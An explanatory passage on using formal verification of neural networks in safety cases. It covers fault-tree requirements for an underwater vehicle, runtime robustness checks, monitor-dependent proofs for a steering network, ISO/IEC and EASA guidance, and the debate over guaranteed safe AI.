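A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the UK, nuclear operators must produce one. Dong and colleagues work through an example with an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and wind-farm cables. They list what could go wrong in each flow of data between components, then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. In one branch, the classifier misidentifies an object, the path planner receives a wrong value, and the vehicle comes too close to the equipment.

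Designers can also use the fault tree in the other direction, to derive a requirement on the classifier from an acceptable accident rate. Suppose that a collision happens only if the classifier makes a dangerous error and a separate acoustic guidance system fails. If designers tolerate one collision in a million missions and the guidance fails in one mission in a thousand, the classifier can make a dangerous error in at most one mission in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, so the requirement is too lax if a single power fault can disable both systems.

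A mission may involve 10,000 images. If any one error could be dangerous, the classifier's error rate would need to be about one in ten million per image. Supporting that rate with a random sample would take about 30 million images without a failure. The estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 above are 3.65% and 23.44%. Real requirements can be looser, because many errors are harmless and the software can compare successive frames. But the classifier may repeat an error across successive frames, which the definition of $\lambda$ doesn't account for because it treats inputs as independent.

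Someone also has to choose the acceptable accident rate. Dong and colleagues propose comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but note that the industry has collected little data on how often these divers and operators fail.

Dong and colleagues' experiment with a wheeled robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign shows why a robustness score cannot replace the whole estimate. Training on adversarial examples made the robot's detector more robust but lowered its average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They conclude that a loss this large can make the system less reliable overall, although the same kind of training had lowered the estimated error rate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the underwater images.

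### Checking each image as it arrives

A system can also run a verifier on every image its camera takes, and hand control to a person or a backup when the proof fails. Each new image then gets its own ball, so it no longer matters that balls around the samples contain almost no new images.

Suppose an attacker has changed an image $x_0$ into $x$, altering no pixel by more than $\delta$, and the verifier proves that the classifier gives one label to the whole ball of radius $\delta$ around $x$. Since $x_0$ lies in that ball, the attack cannot have changed the label. The proof does not show that the label is correct, because the classifier may already have been wrong about $x_0$.

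Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, hoped that the check would also catch ordinary mistakes. They measured each image's robustness radius, the largest radius within which the classifier's label stays constant, and compared correctly classified images, misclassified images and adversarial examples. Their fast verifier gives a lower limit on the radius. The table shows the average over ten images of each kind, for one network per dataset. The FGSM attack takes a single step along the gradient, here of size 0.1, while the Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label.

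| Images | MNIST network, 98.6% accurate | CIFAR-10 network, 73.7% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 0.0175 | 0.0017 |
| Labelled wrongly | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| FGSM | 0.0055 | 0.0017 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

On MNIST, the radius separates correctly labelled images from mislabelled and adversarial ones fairly well. With a threshold of 0.01, the check rejected 75 of 100 mislabelled images, 95 of 100 FGSM examples and every example from the other two attacks, along with 3 of 100 correctly labelled images. If these rates held for the whole test set, the error rate among accepted images would fall from 1.4% to about 0.4%. Roughly three out of four rejected images would be correctly labelled, because such images are much more common. A threshold of 0.014 caught 97% of the mislabelled images but also rejected 13% of the correctly labelled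 ones.

On CIFAR-10 the check could barely distinguish FGSM examples from correctly labelled images, which Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute to the network's low accuracy. The radii there are also smaller than one grey level (0.0039), so the ball around each image contains no other image that a normal file could store. The radius still indicates something about how confident the network is, but it offers no protection against real changes to the picture.

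The attacks that the check caught most easily stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image close to the boundary. An attacker who knows about the check could push the image further past the boundary. Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and believe such images are hard to find on an accurate network, but they did not search for them. As a second defence, they propose checking whether the radii of recent images follow a normal distribution, as they expect for correctly labelled images. They count 25 of 34 networks as having this property, although only 22 pass at their stated cut-off of 0.05. Their combined check also did worse when good and bad images arrived in random order than in separate groups.

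Speed is a further obstacle. A complete verifier took 11 seconds per check on a network with 100 neurons, and finding the radius takes eight or nine checks. The fast verifier took 0.23 seconds per check on a desktop processor for the MNIST network in the table, and testing against a fixed threshold takes only one check per image. A camera with 30 frames a second leaves 0.033 seconds per frame. Current verifiers handle far larger networks, but seldom that fast. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues limited each benchmark to six hours, giving as an example a set of 100 questions with 3.6 minutes each.

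Rejecting images also gives attackers a new way to disrupt the system. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows that an attacker can deliberately make the proof fail, forcing the system to use its backup. For example, if a car's backup is to hand control to its driver, an attacker could trigger the handover by sticking a pattern on a road sign.

### Proofs that depend on a monitor

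Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that reads camera images and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a second, small network to recognise it from the outputs of neurons near the end of the Audi network, where a short list of numbers represents the image.

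The verifier then analyses only the last layers, looking for neuron values at which the recogniser outputs "bends right" and the Audi network outputs "far left". If no such values exist, the property holds whatever the earlier layers compute, so the verifier does not need to analyse how they process millions of pixels.

If neurons may take any value, the verifier finds violations that no road image could cause. Cheng and colleagues therefore restrict each neuron to the range it covered on the training images. If a neuron's values ran from $-0.1$ to 0.6 in training, the proof covers only that range. A monitor in the car checks every new image and raises a warning if a value falls outside its range, because the proof does not cover that image.

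Separate ranges are often too loose, so they also record the differences between neighbouring neurons. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but always stay within 0.1 of each other, and the steering output is the first minus the second. The separate ranges allow any output from $-1$ to 1. The recorded difference narrows the output range to between $-0.1$ and 0.1, which may be enough for a proof.

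With these limits, Cheng and colleagues proved the rule about steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on such a bend, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the recogniser did little better than chance, probably because the network had discarded that information by its last layers, since steering did not require it.

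The monitor can stay quiet when the recogniser is wrong. If the recogniser misses a right-hand bend, the proof doesn't cover that image, even when all the neuron values are normal. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the guarantee a probability of $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the chance that an image shows the condition and the recogniser misses it. If 5% of images show a sharp right bend and the recogniser misses one in fifty of those, $\gamma$ is only 0.1%, but the proof doesn't cover 2% of the sharp right bends.

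The training images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. On another road the monitor might warn constantly, and the paper reports no warning rate. Still, the monitor has an advantage over a fixed set of epsilon-balls, because it shows during use when the proof's assumptions have failed.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) for neural networks. The British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed the 2023 edition as current in August 2026.

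In the introduction, the drafters write that statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis. They call formal methods "complementary to other methods" and accept that an analysis may end without a verdict. They also cite a related standard that treats robustness as only one component of reliability. A proof of local robustness is therefore one kind of evidence under this standard, and the drafters do not claim it is sufficient.

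The standard also describes the inputs of interest differently from most of the research. It uses "domain" to mean a set of inputs characterised by attributes of the environment. For a face detector, these attributes might include a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels, with typically more than 70% of the face visible. A collection of epsilon-balls around photographs is not a domain in this sense. The section on verification covers parts of the input domain as well as the effect of perturbations, and a later section covers changes in robustness during operation.

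The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far issued guidance and a proposal for rules. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper now in its second issue, covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA says a proposed third issue would extend it to more autonomous systems, including some that operate with no person present.

The second issue is the starting point for the rulemaking, according to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety.

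These rules would make robustness one requirement among several. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation trade press, lists technical robustness beside explainability, safety risk mitigation and human oversight. It also quotes EASA as planning a second proposal to link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. The assurance EASA would require depends on how much authority the system has and how much harm its failure could do. A local robustness proof establishes neither, so it could support only part of an application.

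### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and co-authors propose a much more ambitious use of proof, which is to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. These guarantees need a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The taxiing aircraft is a small example. Its world model is a generator and the equations of motion, its specification is "stay on the runway", and its verifier covers every position in the grid. The example supports their view that a useful specification can concern positions and movements instead of pixels.

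Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and other critics answer that a proof is about the symbols in a model. They doubt that anyone can model the physical world accurately enough, or measure its starting state well enough, to rule out harm. Checks around sample images support part of this objection. A network was provably robust on some balls containing images that people read as a different digit, so the specification was wrong even though the proof was correct. The taxiing proof likewise covers only the views its generator can produce.

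The disagreement about images depends on the size of the error in the world model. For a proof to give a number that holds in the real world, Dalrymple and his co-authors need a limit on the total variation distance between generated and real images, or on some equivalent error, but nobody can compute that distance for photographs.
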